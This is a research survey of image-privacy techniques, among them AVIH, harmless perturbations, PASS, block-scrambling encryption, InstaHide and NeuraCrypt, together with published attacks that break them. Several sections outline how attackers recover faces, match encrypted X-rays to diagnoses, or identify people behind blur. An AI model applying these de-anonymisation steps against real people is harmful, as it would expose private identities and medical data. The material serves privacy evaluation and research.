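According to Tang and colleagues, the two attacks exploit different faults. A Type II attack uses features that affect the model but shouldn't, and a Type I attack uses features that the model ignores but should take into account. Their clearest example has two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 0.8 and 1.0, and a small network that has to tell which sphere a point lies on. The network can use only 90 of the dimensions. It still misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10,000, because a random point's length is spread fairly evenly across the dimensions. In those 90 dimensions, the squared length is about 0.58 for a point on the inner sphere and 0.90 for one on the outer. An attacker can take an inner point, keep those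 90 values and set each of the other ten to about 0.2. This moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the network's output.

For photographs, Tang and colleagues trained an auto-encoder and adjusted its internal code instead of the pixels, since direct changes to pixels tend to end up as noise. They changed the apparent gender of 1,000 faces while trying to make FaceNet, a face-recognition network, match each new face to the original person. Thirty people judged whether the results were still faces and whether the gender had changed. The attack met both of these criteria and FaceNet's own threshold for a match 69.8% of the time.

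Defences against small perturbations barely helped against Type I examples. One detector simplifies an image and rejects it if the model's output changes much. When set to reject 10.2% of clean digits, it rejected 12.2% of Type I examples and 77.6% to 98.0% of Type II examples. After retraining on PGD examples, FaceNet handled every new PGD example correctly but only 14.0% of the Type I examples.

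The goal of Ilanchezian and colleagues fits neither definition completely. For gender, it is close to Type I, because the model's answer should stay the same despite a large visible change. For race, the model and people should both fail to identify it, whereas under each definition one of them keeps its answer.

### AVIH: unreadable to people, unchanged for one model

Su and colleagues built a pure Type I method, adversarial visual information hiding (AVIH). Their main case is a face-recognition service that stores a gallery of named photographs in the cloud. A thief who copies the gallery should see only noise, but the service must still match new camera pictures against it. For each photograph x, the owner looks for a protected image x′ that minimizes

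$$\underbrace{\|f_s(x) - f_s(x')\|^2}_{\text{same features}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_G^2 + \sigma_B^2\big)}_{\text{uniform appearance}} \;+\; \mu\,\underbrace{\|x - G(x')\|^2}_{\text{recoverable}}$$

- $f_s$ is the service's recognition model, which stays as it is.
- $\sigma_R^2$, $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much the total brightness of small blocks varies across the image in red, green and blue.
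- $G$ is the key model, a generator network that the owner keeps private.
- $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights.

The owner first trains G to reproduce its input. The last term then shapes x′ so that G turns it back into the original photograph. A generator trained in the same way from a different random start does not recover the photograph, so the random start works like a password.

The middle term replaced a more obvious choice, maximizing the pixel distance from the original. When Su and colleagues tried that, the colours changed completely but the outline of the face remained. Those images had a lower SSIM than the ones from the final method, wrongly indicating that they were less similar to the originals. Making all the blocks about equally bright removes the outline.

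Su and colleagues tested four recognition models on a public collection of faces. They placed one picture of a person among nearly 13,000 others and used that person's remaining pictures to search for it.

| Recognition model | Accuracy, original gallery | Accuracy, protected gallery | SSIM, protected and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.028 |
| ArcFace | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.030 |
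| CosFace | 89.4% | 89.3% | 0.028 |
| SphereFace | 80.3% | 80.6% | 0.029 |

AVIH also worked for ordinary classification. A ResNet-50 had 95.28% accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.53% on the originals.

The protected images work only with the recognition model they were made for. When Su and colleagues tested them on a different model, accuracy was 0% in all four pairings. They count this as a benefit, since a thief can't use the images with other software. But the owner has to recover and protect the whole gallery again whenever the service changes its model.

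AVIH also doesn't hide attributes from the service itself. The features of the protected and original images had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.994, so a classifier that can infer gender or age from the original's features can almost certainly do so from the protected image's. Su and colleagues also trained an attack network on pairs of original and protected images, and it recovered the originals of new images protected with the same key. It failed on images protected with other keys, so they recommend changing keys often.

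### Changes of any size that leave the output the same

AVIH searches for an image with nearly the same features. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* that for some networks, an owner can calculate changes that leave the output exactly the same. They call these changes "harmless perturbations" because they don't harm the network's performance.

A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A. If a change δ satisfies Aδ = 0, then

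$$A(x + \delta) = Ax + A\delta = Ax$$

and every later layer gets the same numbers as before. Multiplying δ by a thousand makes no difference. Linear algebra gives the number of independent directions with this property as

$$n - r$$

where r is the rank of A, the number of independent measurements that the layer makes. Take a layer that only averages two pixels, so that n = 2 and r = 1. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5. Raising the first by 0.6 and lowering the second by 0.6 swaps them, and the average is still 0.5.

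Many real networks have no such directions in the first layer, because it produces more numbers than it takes in. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual first layer of a ResNet-50 turns them into 64 × 16 × 16 = 16,384. Chen and colleagues therefore inserted a narrower layer with 10 filters, which produces 10 × 16 × 16 = 2,560 numbers and leaves 3,072 − 2,560 = 512 such directions.

They then measured how far perturbations of increasing size moved the network's output, as a root mean squared error:

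| Perturbation | Size ε | Size 8ε | Size 32ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.000000000000004 | 0.000000000000004 | 0.000000000000009 |
| Random noise | 0.12 | 1.79 | 5.00 |
| Adversarial | 6.20 | 5.61 | 11.27 |

The errors in the first row come only from numerical rounding. For layers without free directions, Chen and colleagues calculated the direction that affects the output least, and a change of 32ε along it moved the output by only 0.01.

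They hid pictures by choosing the harmless change that moves the image furthest from the original while keeping pixel values within the valid range. The network's accuracy stayed the same, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it by 32.46 points. They call the results unrecognizable to people, but the scores only weakly support this. The average SSIM was 0.47, against 0.68 for the random noise, but by LPIPS the noisy images were more altered, at 0.30 against 0.20. *RAID* measured an LPIPS of 0.24 for ordinary attacks at 16/255, and people can still recognize pictures with changes of that size.

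Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can't recover the original even with the network's parameters, because infinitely many originals would give the same protected image. This is true of the exact original, but an attacker who knows A can remove the 512 free directions and recover the original's exact content in the other 2,560. A generative model might then fill in the missing sixth of the dimensions with plausible values.

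Such changes seldom carry over to another network because the free directions depend entirely on A, and separately trained networks have different parameters. Two unrelated 512-dimensional sets of directions in a 3,072-dimensional space normally overlap only at zero, so a change that has no effect on one network usually affects the other. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to identify models, since a large perturbation designed not to affect one model leaves only that model's output unchanged. Later layers can allow more changes. ReLU, a common step that sets negative values to zero, removes differences between negative values, but the changes this permits vary from image to image.

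### What training on the altered pictures could teach

A network's insensitivity to a change doesn't remove anything from the data. The network for which the owner designed a harmless perturbation gives the same answers on altered and original pictures. If a new network trained on the altered pictures learned similar parameters, it would work on clean pictures too, and it could predict every attribute that the old network's first layer preserves. Chen and colleagues don't test this, because they add the perturbations after training. The result would depend heavily on how the owner picks each perturbation. If its direction varied at random, the new network could learn to ignore it, but if the direction followed the label, it would be a shortcut like those in unlearnable examples.

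The perturbations of Ilanchezian and colleagues carry a more serious risk. They may themselves reveal race, because an attack that raises the loss on a person's race normally uses the race label to compute the change. Fowl and colleagues made their poison in much the same way, and a network trained on it fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly. Someone who trained a new model on the altered faces, with race labels, might therefore predict race from other altered faces better than the original 87%, though the model would probably do badly on clean faces. This is a prediction from the poisoning results, and the face perturbations differ from the poison in budget and method, but it is the first thing to test before anyone relies on such a perturbation.

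Retraining would probably raise gender accuracy too, since the attack never targeted gender. Testing with models trained on clean pictures can therefore make the altered pictures seem more private and less useful than they are.

### From unfamiliar classifiers to retrained ones

Researchers worried early on about classifiers that the owner hadn't planned for. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) altered faces to hide gender while keeping them usable for face matching, and tested them on two gender classifiers not used in the design. On one set of altered photographs, one classifier did no better than guessing, but the other still did better. *Gender Privacy* (2018) warned that images made against one gender classifier may not fool another. *PrivacyNet* (2020) let the user choose which of several attributes to hide and tested the result with commercial software. *InfoScrub* (2020) found that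 two earlier image-editing methods had overfitted to the attribute classifier used in their training.

An unfamiliar classifier is a harder test than the owner's own, but it is still a fixed one. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, let the attacker learn from altered data, without even training a network. They attacked two systems that store faces as lists of features and try to remove gender from those lists while keeping identity:

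1. Collect some face photographs with known gender, and run them through the protection software.
2. Compare a stolen protected list with all of these.
3. Take the most similar ones, and let them vote on the gender.

This attack predicted gender with up to about 90% accuracy, whereas one of the two systems had reported that ordinary classifiers reached close to 50%. The lists must still match two pictures of the same person, and this leaks gender because the strangers a face matcher scores as most similar tend to be of the same gender.

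Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, made the retrained attacker their standard test. In their "probing attack", the attacker runs labelled data through the protection software, as anyone with access to it can, and trains a new classifier on the output. They score each attribute by how much of the possible gain over guessing remains:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on altered data} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy on original data} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

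In one test with voice recordings, always guessing the more common gender gave 80.0% accuracy, while predicting gender from the original recordings gave 99.7%. With an older method, accuracy was still 97.5%, so about 89% of the improvement over guessing remained.

They applied the test to six earlier methods, all of which train the protection software against an opposing classifier. On motion-sensor readings, these classifiers found 0% to 18.2% of the gender signal, while new classifiers found 56.0% to 65.7%. Without retraining, the altered data also seemed less useful than it was. For five of the six methods, a classifier trained on the original readings found at most 10.2% of the signal for the person's activity, the attribute meant to be kept. After further training on the altered readings, it found at least 85.5%.

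The same paper explains the first gap with mutual information. Let S be the hidden attribute, X′ the altered data and φ the opposing classifier. The amount of information that the classifier detects, $I_\phi$, falls short of the true amount by

$$I(X';S) - I_\phi(X';S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S \mid X')\ \|\ P_\phi(S \mid X')\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

KL measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the correct ones. Training the protection software can push $I_\phi$ to zero by making this classifier worse, while the true information stays in the data, where a better classifier could find it.

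### Replacing the picture altogether

PASS does not use an opposing classifier. It keeps a stock of 4,096 real examples and releases one of them in place of each original. A network gives each possible replacement a probability based on its similarity to the original, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Training favours replacements that share the kept attributes. It also spreads the originals of each gender widely over the stock, so that a given replacement could stand for a man or a woman. For example, a photograph of a smiling woman might be replaced with one of a smiling man.

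These are the shares of the signal that retrained classifiers found in altered photographs of faces:

| Attribute | Six earlier methods | PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (hidden) | 83.0–99.9% | 4.9% |
| Smiling (kept) | 75.9–99.8% | 98.3% |
| Young (kept) | 45.4–97.2% | 78.6% |
| High cheekbones (not specified in training) | 75.6–97.0% | 86.7% |
| Mouth slightly open (not specified in training) | 61.1–99.1% | 67.0% |
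| Attractive (not specified in training) | 77.6–94.6% | 58.1% |

The 4.9% score is more convincing than a similar score for an altered photograph, because an altered photograph may contain faint traces that only a stronger network could find. Here the attacker learns only which of 4,096 known pictures the software selected, so her best strategy is to work out how often each one replaces a photograph of a man. Repeated releases would weaken the protection, as they did for the noisy copies in the Gaussian example. The method also publishes other people's real photographs, so those people would have to agree.

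A theorem in *PASS* puts a number on the conflict between correlated attributes. For a single kept attribute U, it reduces to

$$I(X';U) \le I(X';S) + H(U \mid S)$$

where H(U | S) is the uncertainty about U that remains when S is known. Suppose both attributes are evenly split and agree 90% of the time. If the owner hides S completely, the altered data can carry at most 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to determine U.

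Later evaluations differ in how much the attacker may adapt. *CLOAK* (2025), which hides attributes in sensor data, measures privacy loss with a model trained on the raw readings. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) hides chosen attributes from models that answer questions about pictures, using changes of only 6/255. The score for private attributes fell to 23.57 while the score for other questions stayed at 90.53, and the protection held for new and reworded questions. These tests used the same fixed models, though, so they don't show whether the protection would hold against a model trained on protected pictures. The result suggests that a large change is needed mainly to hide something from people, since a small one can be enough against a fixed model.

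*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what an attacker needs to train on protected records: the records themselves, the private attribute for some of the same people, and a way to match the two. Without the matching, she has no labelled examples to train on. If the owner publishes the protection software, she can create them by running her own labelled photographs through it, as in the probing attack.

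## Training models on images that people cannot read

An owner can also scramble a whole training set so that people can't read the pictures but a developer can still train a new model on them. Unlearnable examples have the opposite aim, which is to keep pictures readable to people while preventing models from learning from them. AVIH also makes pictures unreadable, but it fits them to a finished model, so no retraining is needed. The usual example of an owner is a hospital that wants outside developers to build diagnostic models from its scans without seeing them. It might scramble the scans because cryptographic methods with proven secrecy take too much computation to train large networks.

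A model trained on scrambled images can be accurate on other scrambled images but useless on ordinary ones. It can also be accurate on both even when the scrambling hides almost nothing. Accuracy on scrambled images, accuracy on ordinary images, and how well the scrambling hides the content therefore need separate tests.

### Scrambling small blocks with a key

Tanaka (2018), in *Learnable Image Encryption*, introduced the idea of encrypting images against people but not against networks. For CIFAR-10, the method works as follows:

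1. Cut the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Split each 8-bit colour value into its upper and lower four bits, which gives 96 small numbers per block.
3. Reverse the numbers at positions set by a secret key, so that 0 becomes 15 and 1 becomes 14.
4. Shuffle the 96 numbers into an order that the key also sets.
5. Join the numbers into pixels again and put the blocks back in their places.

Every block gets the same treatment. Tanaka matches the network to it with a first layer whose filters each cover exactly one block and move a whole block at a time. To see why this helps, ignore the splitting of bits and scale the pixel values so that reversing one changes its sign. The key is then a matrix S that shuffles values and flips signs, and for any filter w and block b,

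$$(Sw)\cdot(Sb) = w \cdot b$$

For example, a filter with weights (1, −1) gives −0.4 for the pixels (0.2, 0.6). If the key swaps the two values and then flips the sign of the second, the block becomes (0.6, −0.2), and a filter with weights (−1, −1) also gives −0.4. Every first layer that works on plain blocks has an equally good counterpart for scrambled ones, and ordinary training can find it without the key. The split bits complicate this, because a linear filter can't separate two unrelated halves of one number. Tanaka adds several more layers that process each block separately and pass the results to an ordinary network.

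On CIFAR-10, the network reached 86.3% accuracy on scrambled images, compared with 88.4% when trained and tested on plain ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 56.8% and 59.1%. With a conventional image encryption method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 46.8%.

Test images need the same scrambling as the training images, with the same key. In the example, the filter (−1, −1) gives −0.8 on the plain pixels, which is the wrong answer. Tanaka does not report accuracy on plain images, but it is probably too low to be useful.

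*Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Isotropic Network* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2022) extends the argument to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and multiply each patch by a learned matrix. These networks also learn a vector for each position, so they can adapt to a fixed rearrangement of the blocks.

### What attackers recover from scrambled blocks

Tanaka's method has about 10¹⁷⁹ possible keys, too many for an attacker to guess. But it uses the same key for every block, so a 96-by-96-pixel image gives an attacker 576 blocks to learn from.

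Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020), in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*, trained networks to reverse the scrambling on pictures of that size. A network trained on pairs of original and scrambled pictures produced reconstructions with an average SSIM of 0.91, where 1 means identical. An attacker will rarely have such pairs, but a second network trained on scrambled pictures and unrelated plain ones still reached 0.72.

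Later methods defeated these attacks by also moving the blocks around. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, tried to recover a person's general appearance instead of the exact picture. The attacker scrambles her own collection of face photographs, with a new random key on each pass through the data, and trains an image generator to produce a matching face from each scrambled photograph. She doesn't need the owner's key, because pictures scrambled with different keys look similar to a network.

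The table lists these attacks alongside the CIFAR-10 accuracies that MaungMaung and Kiya reported in 2022. The attacks used other images, so the comparison is rough.

| Scrambling | Plain training | Scrambled training | What attacks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka's method | 96.70% | 94.49% | Most of the picture |
| Colours reversed and swapped in each pixel | 95.53% | 91.33% | Outlines and facial style |
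| Blocks moved, rotated and recoloured | 96.07% | 92.72% | Gender, skin colour, beard, glasses |
| Tanaka's method with moved blocks and separate keys | 96.70% | 83.06% | Little beyond an average face |

The most resistant method also lowered accuracy the most. The 92.72% in the third row is less impressive than it looks, because the blocks were 16 by 16 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image contains only four. On larger pictures from ten ImageNet classes, the same method lowered accuracy from 96.10% to 90.11%.

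The evidence for the generator attack is weaker than the evidence for the earlier reconstructions. A face generator returns a plausible face whatever its input, so we should expect some resemblance. MaungMaung and Kiya also tested a classifier on 40 yes-or-no facial attributes, and it was right 80.5% of the time on reconstructed faces and 91.7% on originals. They give no figure for guessing, and always choosing the more common answer would score well on rare attributes such as baldness.

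### InstaHide: blending pictures and flipping signs

A fixed key gives an attacker many examples of the same scrambling. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, avoid this by using fresh random choices for every picture on every pass through the data. The version meant to be most secure blends two private pictures with several public ones:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ \big(\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 p_1 + \dots + \lambda_k p_{k-2}\big)$$

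- $x_1$ and $x_2$ are private training images, with pixel values centred on zero.
- $p_1, \dots, p_{k-2}$ are public images, such as pieces of ImageNet photographs.
- $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are random positive weights that add up to 1.
- $\sigma$ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and $\circ$ multiplies the lists value by value.

The training label is a blend of the private labels with the same weights. A simpler version draws all its pictures from the private set. With blends of four, it gave these accuracies:

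| Data | Plain training | InstaHide, encoded test images | InstaHide, plain test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | 77.4% | 72.6% | 1.4% |

When tested on encoded images, the model averages its predictions over ten encodings of each picture, which is optional for small images but essential on ImageNet. A developer who tested only on encoded images would see 72.6% accuracy and would not know that the model fails on almost every ordinary photograph.

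Huang, Song and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to work out which public images went into each blend. With ten million public images and two in each blend, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations. They also conjectured that it is hard even to tell which encodings share a private picture.

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, disproved the conjecture and recovered the pictures:

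1. Take the absolute value of every pixel value, which cancels the random signs.
2. Train a network to tell whether two encodings share a private picture. The attacker can make the training examples herself from other images. The network was right 91% of the time.
3. Group the encodings by the picture they share.
4. Read the blending weights from the blended labels.
5. Solve for the private pictures by gradient descent, treating the public ones as noise.

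Huang, Song and colleagues published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures. Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 in under an hour. Each private picture is blended into about 100 of the encodings, each time with different pictures, which largely average out. The noisy copies in the Gaussian example failed to hide an attribute for the same reason.

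Adding more public pictures to each blend makes the attack easier, because their sum behaves more like simple noise. Releasing only one encoding of each picture is not enough to protect it either. In a test with blends of four images, an attacker who had the collection of public images identified all three public images in the blend 69% of the time and could subtract them.

### NeuraCrypt: a secret network as the encoder

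Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt*, proposed that a hospital encode its X-rays with a neural network whose parameters are random and secret, then publish the results with their diagnostic labels. The hospital never trains this network. It encodes each X-ray in four steps:

1. Cut the picture into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Pass each patch through several random layers.
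3. Add a random vector that depends on the patch's position, and apply a final random layer.
4. Shuffle the patches into a new order for every picture.

The output is 256 lists of 2,048 numbers each. A developer can train a transformer on these lists because transformers can ignore the order of their patches.

Yala and colleagues measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model scores a patient with the disease higher than one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The average AUC across five diagnoses and X-rays from two hospitals was 83% for a small transformer trained on X-rays encoded with NeuraCrypt and 82% for the same model trained on plain X-rays. The average was still 82% when each hospital used its own secret encoder, so hospitals could pool their data without sharing a key.

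Only a hospital that holds the encoder can use the finished model directly, since new X-rays must be encoded too. Yala and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives developers a reason to work with the hospital.

Yala and colleagues also proved that a perfect encoder exists. It replaces every possible X-ray with another that has the same label, so an attacker learns nothing except the label. To build it, the hospital would have to know the correct label of every possible X-ray, and then it wouldn't need a model. They state that the proof doesn't cover their actual network, and they published a challenge to invite attacks.

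In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the NeuraCrypt challenge, which was to match original X-rays with their encodings, supplied in random order. They matched all 14,643 in under six hours on one machine, whereas random guessing would get one right on average. They also matched 10,000 ImageNet pictures without error, even when the encoder had 15 layers.

For the attack, the researchers made their own random encoders and trained a network to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. When half the pairs were true matches, the network was correct up to 80% of the time. Combining its judgments across patches gave over 95% accuracy for whole pictures, but with 10,000 candidates for each encoding, even a low error rate produces many false matches. The first attempt therefore paired only a small share of the pictures correctly.

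Because of the position vectors, encoded patches from the same place in different pictures resemble each other, whatever the pictures show, so the researchers could undo the shuffling. Knowing the order improved the matching, which in turn helped them correct the order. They could then train a copy of the secret encoder. The encoder has about 30 million parameters and each picture provides half a million numbers, so about 60 correct pairs are enough to determine it.

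The attackers matched encodings to original X-rays they already had; they did not reconstruct unknown ones. This is still a serious failure for medical data, because anyone who holds a patient's X-ray could find its encoding in the published set and read the diagnosis next to it. Yala and colleagues themselves assume that someone with the encoder could easily invert it and recover the original images.

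### Recognizing people behind blur and pixelation

An attacker may not need to reverse the alteration. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained ordinary networks to name people directly from altered photographs. As in the probing attack, the attacker applies the same alteration to labelled photographs and trains on the results. Here, the labelled photographs show the people who might appear in the images under attack.

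They tested pixelation, YouTube's face blurring and P3, a photo-sharing system that encrypts the largest components of a JPEG file and leaves the rest public. A lower P3 threshold encrypts more of the picture. These are the shares of test photographs in which the network's first guess was right:

| Alteration | 40 people | 530 celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.00% | 75.49% |
| Pixelation, 16 by 16 squares | 96.25% | 57.56% |
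| YouTube blur | 57.75% | not tested |
| P3, threshold 20 | 97.50% | 40.02% |
| P3, threshold 1 | 83.75% | 17.42% |
| Random guessing | 2.50% | 0.19% |

The smaller collection had 80 test photographs before blurring, so the difference between 95.00% and 96.25% is one photograph. At that level of pixelation, each of its faces was about 6 by 7 squares.

McPherson and colleagues say they could not identify the blurred faces themselves, though they ran no formal test with viewers. P3's designers had checked it with existing face-recognition software, which failed on the public part of the files, but this tested P3 only against a fixed model.

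The attack can pick a person from a known list but can't reveal the face of someone who isn't on it. The training and test photographs came from the same collections, which probably made recognition easier than it would be in new footage.

### Why useful scrambling leaks

Any pattern that lets a developer's network learn is also available to an attacker's network. InstaHide's random signs leave the absolute values of the pixels unchanged, and the attacker starts with the same values that the developer's model learns from. Similarly, Tanaka's method preserves the relationships within each block, and pixelation preserves the broad layout of a face.

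Carlini, Deng and colleagues turned this into a theorem about telling two pictures apart. Suppose an attacker has two plain pictures and an encoding of one of them, and the encoding supports many different yes-or-no tasks. To work out which picture was encoded, the attacker can train a classifier for each task on encoded pictures, apply them all to the encoding, and choose the plain picture whose true answers better match the classifiers' outputs.

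Weak classifiers can together identify which of two pictures is correct. If the pictures differ on ten attributes and each attribute's classifier is right 75% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote picks the correct picture about 95% of the time. The theorem makes this precise for encodings that work on a wide range of tasks.

This argument does not rule out an encoding made for a single task, which could replace each picture with its label. That would hide everything else about the picture and allow perfect accuracy, but the owner would need a classifier that already works perfectly to make it. Carlini, Deng and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single task, either an attacker can tell encodings apart or someone can extract an almost perfect classifier from the encoding method.

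The theorems concern a weak kind of leak, since telling two pictures apart is much easier than reconstructing one. Carlini, Garg and colleagues point out that the theorems also don't cover encodings with a secret key. A key makes an attack harder because the attacker can't produce labelled examples with the owner's encoder. The attackers of NeuraCrypt and of the block-scrambling methods avoided this problem by training on many random keys of their own.

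### Measuring what survives

Cao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Encrypted Images Still Train Neural Networks?*, tried to put a number on how much of an image survives scrambling. Their measure gives each pair of pixels a score that depends on the distance between them:

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6 - 18d}}$$

Here d is the distance as a share of the image's diagonal. The score is close to 1 for neighbouring pixels, 0.5 at a third of the diagonal and almost zero for opposite corners. The total over all pairs represents the information in the arrangement of the image's pixels.

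Cao and colleagues prove that swapping two pixels never raises the total. Take any third pixel, and let its scores with the two be m₁ and m₂ before the swap. Under their rule for moved pixels, the swap reduces the sum of these scores by

$$(m_1 - m_2)^2$$

By the paper's measure, swapping nearby pixels loses little information, and moving pixels a long way loses more. The paper's method, the random vortex transformation, repeatedly twists the picture using random functions. People struggle to recognize the result, but nearby pixels tend to stay together. ResNets and vision transformers trained on the twisted pictures lost between 0.3% and 6.5% in accuracy. Larger losses of measured information went with larger losses of accuracy.

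That supports the measure as a guide to how easily a network can learn from an image, but it is little evidence about secrecy. An attacker who works out how the owner moved the pixels can put them back, so a shuffle that scores badly on this measure may destroy no information. The features that keep accuracy high in the twisted pictures are also the ones that a network like McPherson and colleagues' would use to identify people. Pictures are therefore not necessarily safe to publish just because people cannot recognize them.

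### Blurring or covering faces

Ordinary redaction is also a large change to training data, but it affects only part of each picture. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers marked the faces in ImageNet, then blurred or completely covered them. They compared networks ranging from AlexNet, an early deep network, to ResNet and DenseNet. Blurring the faces lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and covering them lowered it slightly more.

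Obscuring faces in ImageNet lowers accuracy only slightly because the labels name objects and animals, and most of the faces belong to people who happen to be in the picture. Most of each photograph is unchanged, so the trained model needs no secret encoder and should work on ordinary photographs.

Covering a face protects the person in the picture better than blurring it. A blurred face can still contain enough detail for a network to identify the person, as the tests on YouTube's blur showed. Covering the face leaves no facial pixels to learn from, although hair, clothes and companions may still reveal who the person is. Neither method suits a task that depends on the face. For example, a model can't learn to detect smiles from pictures in which every mouth is covered.
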